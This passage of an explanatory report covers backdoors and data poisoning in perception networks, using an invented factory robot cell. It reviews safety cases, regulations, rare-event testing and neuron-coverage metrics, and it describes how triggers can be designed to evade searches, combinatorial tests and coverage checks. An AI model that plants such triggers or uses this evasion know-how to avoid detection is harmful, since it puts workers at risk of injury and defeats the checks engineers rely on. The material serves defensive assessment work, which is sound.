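A separate test set can favor a backdoored model if it comes from the same poisoned data as the training set. Suppose the factory drew its 5,000 test images at random from the same delivery as the training images. About 50 of them would show the badge and carry a false distance. The backdoored estimator would match the false label on about 48 of these, while a clean estimator would place the workers correctly and be marked wrong on all 50. With the illustrative accuracies from the start, the backdoored estimator would score 98.0% overall and the clean one 97.1%, so a developer comparing the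 scores would choose the backdoored one.

Hawkins and colleagues want the verification data hidden from the developers, and they suggest that critical models may need separate teams or organisations. If the second team collects and labels its own images, the honest estimator again does better, but only by the original 0.1 points, because these images contain no badges.

Combining several images can help the attacker, because majority voting makes the more common answer more likely to be accepted, and while the badge is in view, the more common answer is the attacker's. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that accepts the majority answer from a series of frames, using a pedestrian detector that is right in 80% of frames. If the errors were independent, a majority of five frames would be right 94% of the time. The badge makes the estimator wrong in 96% of frames, so by the same calculation,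 a majority of five would be wrong 99.9% of the time.

Some safety guidance concentrates on unfamiliar inputs. One of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) objectives for autonomous systems is "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." This would cover a stranger's odd clothing but not the trigger badge, which was in the training data, so a monitor that raises an alarm only for unfamiliar images would miss it.

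Security-informed safety cases account for deliberate attacks, though they predate the concern about backdoors in neural networks. Robin Bloomfield, Kateryna Netkachova and Robert Stroud argued in *Security-Informed Safety* (2013) that a system that isn't secure can't be considered safe. They propose examining how an attack would affect each claim in an existing safety case and the evidence for it. This adds claims about the supply chain, which for a perception model includes images, labels, downloaded weights and training services. The evidence can also become outdated, because a search for backdoors is only as good as the detection methods available when engineers ran it.

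### Four claims about the robot cell

For the invented cell, a security-informed argument could divide the main claim, that no trigger in the estimator leads to an injury, into four parts:

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody planted a trigger | Records of who took and labelled each image; distances measured again on a sample; a training run that the factory repeats itself | The factory started from a downloaded network and doesn't know how its maker trained it |
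| The finished estimator contains no trigger | Tests with objects found in the cell; a search of the model for inputs that act as triggers; proofs for limited kinds of change | The searches and proofs cover small patches, and the trigger is a gesture or a change in the light |
| A triggered output would be noticed | Tests of the plausibility checks and of a second distance measurement, using a dummy with a known trigger | The badge puts a believable body in the wrong place, and engineers tuned the checks on ordinary mistakes |
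| An unnoticed false output would not injure anyone | Tests in which engineers send the controller the most dangerous false positions they can construct while the scanner is running | The controller ignores the scanner whenever the estimator reports an empty floor |

An injury requires all four claims to fail together, so any one of them would be enough if the factory could establish it completely. The factory can't simply multiply the claims' chances of being false, because an attacker makes the failures related. If each chance were one in a hundred, multiplying would put the risk at one in a hundred million, but only unrelated failures would justify that figure. Someone who can slip false images past a data check has probably also read about the published search methods and chosen a trigger that they miss. The factory should therefore assess each claim as if the others had already failed.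 For the search, it should measure the share it finds of backdoors designed to escape it, which will be lower than the share it finds in a standard benchmark.

The claim that nobody planted a trigger differs from the claim that none is present. Poisoning can fail, as it nearly did at low rates in Coster's experiments, so a model trained on bad data may still be harmless. An attacker can also add a trigger after training, as Younesi and colleagues did by adding a second network to a finished controller. The data records would then contain no sign of it, and only an examination of the delivered file could reveal the change. The factory needs both claims because they rely on different evidence, and an attacker who defeats one may not have defeated the other.

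The downloaded network is a serious defeater because starting from one is so common. The factory may have complete records of its own 20,000 images but none for the images used to train the downloaded network, and a backdoor can survive adaptation, as Gu and colleagues found with the Swedish signs. Training from scratch would remove this defeater, but the estimator would probably be less accurate, with more ordinary misses. A safety case would have to make that trade-off explicitly.

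To keep track of such doubts, *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the reasons for including or dismissing each defeater, the assumptions behind that judgement and how severely it could damage the argument. A card for the search of the estimator might look like this:

- **Defeater:** the search may miss triggers that are not small patches.
- **Rationale:** the evidence covers patches up to 5% of the image, while the claim covers all triggers.
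- **Underlying assumption:** an attacker would choose a printed object, because it is the easiest kind of trigger to bring into the cell.
- **Severity:** if the assumption is false, the search gives no support to the claim.

The assumption is the most useful entry because, if the team dismisses the defeater and a paper on gesture triggers later appears, a reviewer can see which judgement to revisit. *Defeater Cards* also warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters. For example, a team might print the badge from this scenario, show that the scanner stops the arm, and record backdoors as dealt with. The test would be valid for the badge and any other trigger with the same effect, but not for a trigger that changed how the controller uses the scanner.

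A laser scanner can't distinguish a worker from a parts trolley, so it stops the robot arm for both. To avoid stops for trolleys, an engineer may program the controller to ignore the scanner when the camera-based pose estimator detects no person. A trigger that makes people vanish from the estimator's output, like the one Zhang and colleagues planted in pose estimators, would then get past both sensors. The fix is to wire the scanner directly to the arm's stop circuit and accept the extra stops. The stopping distance also has to allow for reach, because a scanner at ankle height detects a worker's legs, but the hands may be much closer to the arm.

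If the factory connects the scanner correctly, the safety case should rely mostly on the claim that an unnoticed error would not injure anyone, because the evidence for that claim doesn't depend on knowing the trigger. This works because the arm can stop safely. A car in the fast lane can't stop safely whenever two sensors disagree, and an aircraft just above the runway has even fewer options. Safety cases for those systems have to rely more on the claims about planting and searching for triggers, although the evidence for those claims is harder to obtain.

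### What the rules ask for in late 2026

No single rule requires an argument like this one. For cars, the closest is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard, and it covers AI in safety-related systems of mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. According to ISO, it describes properties of AI systems that manufacturers can use to build "a convincing safety assurance claim for the absence of unreasonable risk". It focuses on machine learning but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

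In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, summarise what the specification requires. Manufacturers must begin with an assurance argument and a set of safety requirements, and link every requirement to the data that serve it. They must analyse each dataset for insufficiencies that could affect safety. Once the vehicle is on the road, they must monitor the AI system and re-approve any modified version before releasing it.

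This summary does not mention poisoning, and neither does ISO's description of the scope. False labels would be a dataset insufficiency, so an analyst could treat the badge under the data requirements. But a link between a requirement and a dataset shows what the data are for, and the poisoned images would have the same link as the others. The duty to approve modified versions would help against a backdoor introduced by a software update, if the approval involves more than repeating the old accuracy tests.

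ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), covers deliberate attacks on cars. It applies to a poisoned dataset only if the manufacturer's own threat analysis names that threat. Its provisions on dividing responsibilities with suppliers are the most useful part for backdoors, since a manufacturer could use them to require a data vendor to keep records and report tampering.

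UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, is built around the safety case. It lists topics a safety case must address and leaves the choice of technology to the developer. The four claims would fit its format, each with its supporting evidence and open defeaters.

Aviation authorities are still turning their principles into rules. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published a second issue of its machine learning guidance in 2024. In it, EASA expects applicants to identify information-security risks to an AI system and its datasets that could affect safety, which can include poisoning. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI and invited comments. The US Federal Aviation Administration set out its approach in a 2024 roadmap. The standards bodies SAE, in the US, and EUROCAE, in Europe, have worked together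 on a process for developing and certifying aircraft systems that contain machine learning. The document, designated ARP6983 and ED-324, was still a draft in 2025.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, on high-risk AI systems, requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)" or "pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning)". The second category would cover the factory's downloaded network. The article does not state how much evidence is enough. A developer could comply by keeping good records and searching for triggers, or argue that some measure was not appropriate in a particular case.

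These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Even then, Article 15 won't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which the Act leaves to their own EU laws. The European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adds AI rules under those laws.

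## Can ordinary testing find a trigger that almost never occurs?

Safety cases for machine learning rely on testing the model with images it has not seen. Such a test can expose a backdoor only if some of the images contain the trigger, so the chance of exposing it depends on how often the trigger occurs and how many images the testers use.

### The chance of meeting the trigger

Let $p$ be the probability that one randomly drawn image contains the trigger, and $n$ the number of images in the test. Each image lacks the trigger with probability $1-p$. If the draws are independent, all $n$ images lack it with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of meeting it at least once is

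$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use the same formula for the chance that a program fails at least once in $n$ inputs. Its results for three triggers are:

| Images tested | Trigger in 1 image in 10,000 | Trigger in 1 in a million | Trigger in 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
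| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | 63% | 1.0% |
| 3 million | over 99.9% | 95% | 3.0% |

Testers need about 3 million images for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million trigger at least once. Even then they may see it only once or twice, which is too few to estimate well how often it occurs. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), estimating a probability of about $10^{-r}$ with an error of 10% takes $10^{r+2}$ random samples, or 100 million images for this trigger. The number of sightings varies by roughly its own square root, so an error of 10% requires about 100 sightings.

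### What a test without failures proves

Testers more often have the opposite problem. They have seen no failures and want to know how high the failure rate could still be. One answer is the highest rate at which a run of $n$ tests without failures would still happen 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

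The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 100,000 tests without a failure, testers can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about one in 33,000. That means that if the rate were higher, the tests would have produced at least one failure at least 95% of the time. For 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6 instead of 3.

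The rule assumes that the test inputs come from the same mix as the inputs in use, that the tests are independent, that the failure rate stays constant, and that testers recognise every failure.

Under the rule, very reliable systems need an enormous amount of testing. Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, considered a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Running one copy of the system long enough to expect a single failure would take more than a million years, and running 10,000 copies would take 114 years. Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough, because the frequent faults appear early and the rare ones remain. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a command and control system whose expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the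 40th failure and the 130th, while the total running time rose almost twelvefold. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Some still see value in statistical testing despite this. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that where they can, merely following a standard can miss a chance to reduce risk.

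Performance level d allows the invented robot cell up to $10^{-6}$ dangerous failures per hour, which is in the range Butler and Finelli call moderate reliability. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 3 million hours without a dangerous failure to demonstrate that rate. One cell would take 342 years to accumulate those hours, but 1,000 cells running day and night would take 125 days. That is expensive but possible, so the amount of testing is not the main obstacle to ruling out a trigger in a robot cell.

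### An attacker's timing and a camera's frames

The bound of $3/n$ holds only for the mix of inputs in the test, and an attacker can change that mix afterwards. Suppose the factory tests 3 million independent images without a badge and finds no error as large as a metre, which gives a bound of one in a million. If someone later gives the badge to workers who make one visit in ten, the estimator will be wrong by a metre in 9.6% of images, almost 100,000 times the bound. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even without an attacker, engineers cannot test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

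Video adds a separate problem because its images are not independent. The badge is usually in view for a whole visit or not at all, so hundreds of images from one visit are little better than copies of each other. At an illustrative 30 images a second, one camera produces 3 million images in less than 28 hours, but with ten visits an hour, those images show only about 278 visits. If the testers count visits, the rule of three gives a bound of about 1.1%, more than 10,000 times weaker than the bound from counting images.

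Even the visits may not be independent. If the trigger is a piece of clothing, testers need to count the differently dressed people who walked in. If twelve workers each have one outfit that they always wear, the exact formula gives a bound of 22%. Thumm and colleagues counted 265 billion simulated encounters, but these replay recordings of a single test subject, so they amount to one test for anything that depends on the person's appearance. Testers therefore have to choose what to count based on the trigger they are worried about, and they can't tell which choice is right if the trigger is unknown.

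### Errors that the score hides

A test set may contain the trigger without anyone noticing. An estimator that is right on 98% of 100,000 images makes 2,000 mistakes, and one triggered mistake lowers its score by 0.001 percentage points. Chance differences in which images are selected for the test set move the score by about 0.04 points. Testers have a better chance of finding the triggered mistake if they sort mistakes by size, because an error of a metre stands out among errors of a few centimetres. Someone still has to open that image, notice the badge and photograph the same worker without it. Otherwise the image will probably be filed as an unexplained error.

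A test set drawn from the poisoned delivery contains the trigger in about 50 of the cell's 5,000 images, but the estimator's errors on them go undetected because their labels are false. The factory can keep the images and measure the distances again from another source, such as a laser scan recorded at the same moment. The estimator would then fail on about 48 of the 50 badge images.

Measuring all 5,000 again may be too expensive, but the factory can apply the rule of three to a random sample, because the attacker has already altered the images and can no longer react. If 1% of the labels are false, a sample of 300 will include at least one with 95% probability. If 0.08% are false, the rate at which Zhang, Fan and colleagues poisoned the COCO dataset, the sample has to be about 3,700. This assumes that a new measurement exposes the alteration. A new measurement would not expose the brightness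 gradient that Gulyás planted with correct labels.

### Making a rare failure less rare

Testers can also draw inputs that make the rare event more likely. Recent work on this comes mostly from language models, which predict the next piece of a text. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how likely three small models were to output one particular, very improbable word or word fragment when given random text from a specified source. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to learn the true probabilities and chose outputs with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method then had only 65,536 runs. With so few runs, ordinary sampling almost always counts zero, and a count of zero cannot distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

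One of their approaches is importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a different distribution $Q$, in which failures are more common than in the real distribution $P$, and corrects for the change by weighting each failure:

$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\!\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure at } x]\right]$$

Suppose the badge appears in one in a million real images in the robot cell, and testers put it in half of their test images, changing nothing else. The estimator fails on 48% of the test images. Each failure has a weight of $10^{-6}/0.5$, or two in a million, so the estimated failure rate is 0.96 in a million, the correct value. This takes a few hundred images, compared with about 100 million for ordinary sampling. But the testers have to know about the badge. If their test images never show it, they will count zero failures, as they would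 with ordinary sampling. If the images show it too seldom, the few failures that appear have very large weights, and the estimate becomes unstable or collapses, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage.

Wu and Hilton automated the choice of $Q$ by using the model's own gradients to search for inputs that favour the rare output. They note that this search can fail even when the probability is easy to work out. For example, if a model computes the cryptographic function SHA-256, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen result, yet each result is about equally likely. Their alternative works without searching for inputs. It splits the model's internal values into two parts, treats the parts as unrelated, and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial cases.

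In Wu and Hilton's comparison, importance sampling performed best. Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the test on the same models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They found that importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest outputs, while the recombination method gave estimates that were too high. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the scoring. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which also replaced the zeros with small positive numbers. Parulekar and Liu left out the adjustment because an assessor wouldn't know the true probabilities.

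They also proposed a method based on an older technique, adaptive multilevel splitting, which estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. One in a million, for example, is the product of six probabilities of one in ten. At each step the method keeps the internal states closest to the rare output, generates variations of them, and measures what share gets closer still. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average than those of the recombination method, but they varied more. The recombination method did better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, because it tended to overestimate, and a safety assessor might reasonably prefer that.

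Neither paper tested a planted backdoor, and the models had at most four layers. Splitting needs a score that rises as inputs get closer to causing the failure. A backdoor that reacts to half a badge would provide such a score, but one that has no effect until the whole badge is visible might not. These methods also need a precise description of the inputs, which exists for random text but not for a factory floor.

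Wu and Hilton suggest a use that would suit hidden triggers better. A tester could define a distribution that gives some probability, however tiny, to every input that might occur in use, and then estimate whether the model ever produces a catastrophic output on it. The estimate would indicate whether any input makes the cell fail badly, but not how often the cell fails. To avoid false alarms, they add, catastrophe would have to be defined so strictly that the model could not meet the definition by accident. For the cell, "a person within reach reported as out of reach" would not qualify, because the honest estimator makes that error 1% of the time.

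### Testing every combination of listed attributes

Engineers can list the attributes of a scene and test every combination that matters, instead of drawing scenes at random. For the cell, the list might contain ten attributes, such as lighting, posture, headwear, carried object and arm position, with four values each. That makes $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, different scenes, which is too many to stage.

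Combinatorial testing reduces the number of scenes needed by requiring only that every combination of values for any $t$ attributes appear in at least one scene. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) explain in *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* that this works for ordinary software because most faults come from interactions between only a few parameters. They then applied the idea to a network's neurons instead of to scenes. With ten attributes of four values each, there are 120 ways to choose three attributes, and each choice has $4^3 = 64$ combinations of values, for 7,680 in total. A single scene contains 120 of these, one for each choice of three attributes, so at least 64 scenes are necessary.

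| Attributes combined | Combinations to include | Minimum number of scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 16 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 64 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 256 |
| all 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

Covering every combination of three attributes takes somewhat more than 64 scenes, because with ten attributes some combinations have to repeat. Even if scenes are chosen at random, with every value equally likely, about 760 are enough to include all 7,680 combinations with 95% probability.

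Three-way testing finds some backdoors that would go unnoticed for a long time in ordinary operation. Suppose the trigger is a worker who crouches in dim light while carrying a box. If 2% of visits involve crouching, 5% dim light and 5% a box (invented figures), and the three are independent, the trigger appears in one visit out of 20,000. Testers would need to watch about 60,000 ordinary visits for a 95% chance of seeing it, while a three-way test set is certain to include it.

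Testers may not recognise a trigger from a single test. If the backdoor responds only half the time, they have to run each scene five times for a 97% chance of seeing at least one error, and an isolated error looks like any other mistake until someone reruns the scene.

An attacker who knows the test method can add another condition to the trigger. For any four attributes, a set of 100 scenes covers at most 100 of the 256 value combinations, so it misses at least 156 possible four-way triggers. The observation that failures tend to involve only a few parameters describes accidental programming mistakes, and an attacker can design a trigger that depends on more.

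Tests can also miss a trigger if the values on the testers' list are too coarse. Younesi and colleagues used a trigger zone of 20 by 20 centimetres on the floor. If the list divides the floor into two-by-two-metre areas, a scene with the worker in the right area has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of placing them in the trigger zone.

The badge isn't on the list. Testers could add an attribute for marks on clothing, with the factory's own badge as one value, and would then catch a backdoor that uses that badge. But they can't list every mark an attacker might print. A patch of ten by ten pixels in eight colours has $8^{100}$ possible patterns, a number with 91 digits. Testers would not need to try them all, because the model would react to many similar patterns in the same way, as the paper copies of the "Baby on Board" sign suggest, but nobody knows how many they would need.

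### Why chip testers have a list

A hardware trojan, a malicious circuit added to a chip, closely resembles a backdoor. It stays inactive until a trigger occurs, usually several internal signals taking unusual values at once, and then changes an output or leaks data. Hardware testers have an advantage because a chip has a finite set of signals, each either 0 or 1. *Design for Trust Utilizing Rareness Reduction* (Jayasena and Mishra, 2023) defines the rareness of a signal as the smaller of its probabilities of being 0 and of being 1, so a signal that is 0 for 10% of the time in simulation has a rareness of 0.1. Testers can calculate this for every signal in a design, list the rare ones and construct inputs that force them to their rare values. An older method, MERO, does this many times for each rare signal (1,000 times in one experiment) in the hope that some of the inputs will also set off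 the whole trigger.

The number of possible combinations is again the difficulty. *DETERRENT* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a design with 150 rare signals, where an attacker who uses four of them has about 20 million possible triggers. MERO activated only 0.2% of the triggers on one processor. Gohil and colleagues trained a program to find large groups of rare signals that a single input can activate together, so that each input tests many combinations. They reported activating 95.75% of the triggers. They needed a copy of the design without the trojan, and they assumed that the attacker builds the trigger from rare signals.

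A company that buys finished processors has no such copy. Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *COVERT*, therefore drew up the list from an openly published processor and used a language model to write programs that cause the rare events on purpose. They ran the programs on two other processors, which they treated as sealed products. The programs triggered 253 of the 304 rarest events on one and 86 of 101 on the other. An attacker would choose from the events that the tests miss. They also left out signals of the published processor that never changed during the ordinary programs they used to measure rareness, although these are the rarest signals and would attract a trojan designer.

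Testers have no equivalent of the signal list for images. The badge is a relation among thousands of pixels that changes with distance, angle and light, so no single pixel value is suspicious, and nothing in the estimator's design specifies the badge. Software can list all of a network's neurons, which are the closest thing to a chip's signals. But nobody wrote down what a given neuron should respond to, whereas a chip designer knows what makes a given signal 1.

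One idea from chip design does carry over. Jayasena and Mishra simplify circuits so that they contain fewer rare signals that could trigger a trojan, which makes the remaining triggers easier to test. A factory can do something similar by narrowing what its cameras see. If every worker wears the same plain overalls, the lighting is fixed and nobody may bring other objects into the cell, testers can stage most of what the estimator will process in use, and a supervisor can notice a badge as a breach of the rules. A car manufacturer can't do this because it doesn't control what pedestrians wear.

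## Does neuron coverage reveal a backdoor?

Much as chip testers have a list of signals, software testers have a program's statements and branches, and a tool can record which of them ran during the tests. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that misbehaves only when its input is the hexadecimal number 0xdeadbeef. Random tests will almost never hit that one value among about 4.3 billion. A coverage report would still show that the tests had never run the faulty branch, and an engineer could read the code to find the condition that activates it.

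Structural coverage measures, such as neuron coverage, are most useful when the figure is low, because a gap points to something nobody has examined. A high figure is weaker evidence. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work suggesting that a test suite's code coverage may not correlate with its ability to find defects.

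The program that runs a neural network does the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a backdoor usually adds no branch in the code for a test to find. For the same reason, Pei and colleagues could reach 100% code coverage with a single random input on most of the systems they tested. That input activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, so they proposed counting activated neurons instead of executed lines of code.

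### Six measures on four neurons

A neuron adds up weighted values from the previous layer and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that turns negative results into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Take an invented layer of four neurons whose activations always lay between 0 and 10 on the training images. Testers run two ordinary images and one with a trigger:

| Neuron | Ordinary image 1 | Ordinary image 2 | Triggered image |
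|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 12 |

Five of the common measures give these results:

| Measure | What it counts | Ordinary images | All three images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold (here 0) on at least one image | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| k-multisection coverage | Sections reached, after splitting each neuron's training range into k equal parts (here 2) | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
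| Neuron boundary coverage | Limits crossed, counting the lowest and the highest training value of each neuron | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | Highest training values exceeded | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Top-k coverage | Neurons that were among the k most active in their layer (here 1) on at least one image | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The trigger drives neuron D to 12, outside its training range, so both boundary measures increase. Neuron coverage doesn't change, because D was already slightly active on an ordinary image and therefore counted as covered at a threshold of 0. With a threshold of 2, the ordinary images would cover three neurons and the triggered image would add the fourth. Whether the trigger changes neuron coverage can therefore depend on the threshold the tester chooses.

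The sixth measure adapts modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which engineers use to test high-integrity software. If a program stops the arm when someone is near and the arm is moving, testers have to show that each of these two conditions can change the decision by itself. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) applies this to networks by treating a neuron in one layer as the condition and a neuron in the next layer as the decision. A pair of images covers the two neurons if both change and no other neuron in the condition neuron's layer does. For each of the two neurons, "change" can mean either switching on or off or a large enough change in value, which makes four variants. The two ordinary images in the example fail the on/off version because B switches on while D switches off. In a layer of hundreds of neurons, two images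 will nearly always switch several at once.

Even the simplest measure has more than one definition. *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, counts a neuron only if it exceeds the threshold on every test input. Taken literally, this gives 2 of 4 in the example (A and C), and adding tests can lower the figure but never raise it. An assessor who receives a neuron coverage figure from a supplier needs to ask which formula and threshold produced it. ETSI also warns that coverage measures are not sufficient to make a network more robust and that testers shouldn't rely on them alone.

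### A poisoned digit reader

*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, including researchers at NASA Ames, 2022) tests whether the metrics react to a backdoor. The researchers used MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They added a white square to the bottom right corner of 600 training images, a poisoning rate of 1%, so that the trained network would read any digit with the square as a 7. The network classified 98.63% of ordinary test images correctly and 10.38% of test images with the square. About one digit in ten is a 7, so the backdoor must have worked almost every time.

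They then drew 1,000 clean test images at random and replaced some of them with triggered ones:

| Triggered images among 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.52% | 97.70% | 96.74% | 95.76% | 93.96% | 92.32% | 89.60% |

For each set, they computed the six measures in 14 settings, with different thresholds and values of k. The settings behaved as follows as the share of triggered images grew:

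| Coverage | Settings |
|---|---|
| Rose | k-multisection with 10 and with 1,000 sections; top-k with k = 1,000; neuron boundary; strong neuron activation |
| Fell | top-k with k = 10; neuron coverage with threshold 0.5; two MC/DC variants |
| Hardly changed | neuron coverage with thresholds 0.2 and 0.75 |
| Stayed at 100% | neuron coverage with threshold 0; the loosest MC/DC variant |
| Stayed at 0% | the strictest MC/DC variant |

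Usman and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage and MC/DC cannot tell the sets apart. Their top-k coverage result is hard to interpret. By definition, a larger k can only make a neuron easier to cover, yet their table gives 88.57% at k = 10 and 1.0% at k = 1,000 for a small network, LeNet-1. Their tool evidently counts something stricter than the definition, perhaps every rank that a neuron has held within its layer. The rise at k = 1,000 and the fall at k = 10 therefore deserve little weight.

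It is also hard to judge the size of the five rises, because Usman and colleagues rescale each measure by its own largest change before comparing them, so a rise of a tenth of a point and a rise of twenty points look the same. Their tool also counts how many images exceeded each limit, which is more informative. The most affected neuron left its training range on one image in the set without triggers, and on 64.6 images, averaged over five repetitions, in the set with 100 triggered images. Across all neurons, the average number of images above the upper limit was only 0.07, so the signal comes from a few neurons. Strong neuron activation coverage, as a percentage, hides this signal because it counts a neuron once whether one image or 64 pushed it over the limit.

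### What the testers already knew

This experiment measures how coverage changes on triggered images that the testers made themselves. The testers did not discover a backdoor. If the 1,000 images had come from ordinary use and contained no white squares, all 14 figures would have matched those for the clean set.

Even when the trigger was available, coverage added little, because anyone with correct labels would have noticed that accuracy had fallen by almost nine points. Simple mixing predicts this fall, since 90% of 98.52 plus 10% of 10.38 is 89.7. Coverage has an advantage only when labels are missing or false, because it can be computed without them. In the invented robot cell, the backdoored estimator would score well on a test set from the poisoned delivery, but its activations on the badge images might still look odd.

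A rise in coverage also doesn't show what caused it. When Usman and colleagues repeated the experiment with adversarial examples and an untampered network, coverage rose in ten of the 14 settings, and the most affected neuron left its range on 69.2 images, close to the backdoor figure. Coverage also rose in most settings when they used clean images with more kinds of digit. Because the measures react to many kinds of varied or unusual input, a tester still has to look at the images to find the cause.

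The white square was probably an easy case, too. The corners of MNIST images are almost always black, so a bright patch there produces values that ordinary digits never produce. A printed badge on overalls sits among logos, pockets and folds. The neurons that react to the badge may already react to these features.

### Clean or poisoned ranges

The boundary measures compare each activation with a range taken from the training images, so they can miss a triggered test image if the training images also included triggered ones. In the four-neuron example, suppose neuron D had reached 13 on a triggered training image. Its range would then be 0 to 13, its activation of 12 on the triggered test image would fall inside that range, and both boundary measures would stay at zero.

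Usman and colleagues do not state which version of the training set they used to compute the ranges. According to the *Getting Started Guide* for their tool, the software automatically downloads the standard MNIST images, and the guide lists no poisoned set. The counts also suggest that the training images were clean. If the 600 triggered training images had been used to set a neuron's range, a new triggered image would exceed the highest of them in at most about 1 case in 601, since each of the 601 images is equally likely to have the highest value. For 100 triggered test images, that is an average of at most about 0.17 crossings per neuron. A neuron with 64.6 crossings is very hard to explain unless the ranges came from clean images.

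A researcher who plants a backdoor still has the clean original images, but a factory that buys a trained estimator may have only the supplier's data, which include the 200 badge images. In that case, the boundary measures could fail to flag even images with a badge.

If neuron ranges are computed from poisoned data, k-multisection coverage might still show a trace of the backdoor. With D's range stretched to 13, ordinary test images would never reach its upper section, and a tester could look up which training images did. But many sections go unreached for harmless reasons. In the example, ordinary images don't reach B's upper section either. Usman and colleagues split each neuron's range into 1,000 sections in three small digit networks that they had not poisoned, and all 10,000 standard test images together still left between 40% and 46% of the sections untouched.

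### A runway network

The group also measured coverage for TaxiNet, which uses a camera image of the runway to estimate the sideways distance of an aircraft's nose from the centre line and the aircraft's angle to it. They tested a tiny version that reduces each image to 8 by 16 pixels. Its 7,386 test images reached 62.35% of the sections when each neuron's range was divided into 10, compared with 85% to 99% for the networks that classify digits and everyday objects. Usman and colleagues suggest that the simulated test images may not exercise the network well, which is a reasonable inference from low coverage.

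Usman and colleagues didn't poison TaxiNet, so this part of their work provides no evidence about backdoors in regression models. TaxiNet's neuron coverage at threshold 0 was 67.65%, which is consistent with 23 active neurons out of 34. An engineer could examine the 11 silent neurons one at a time, for instance by searching the training data for images that activate them. Usman and colleagues note that a neuron the tests never cover may be unnecessary, in which case developers could remove it, or the tests may be too narrow. A silent neuron could also be part of a backdoor, as an unexecuted branch in a program could be, but it is harder to inspect because it has a list of weights instead of a readable condition.

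### The dispute over neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues searched for images that both activate many neurons and make several independently trained networks disagree. They warned that high coverage alone may not expose many errors. Later tools often used coverage as the main guide, and this soon drew criticism.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) argues that the errors credited to high coverage probably came from the way testers generated the images. The testers used methods that search for adversarial examples, which are so common that such a search will find them with or without a coverage target.

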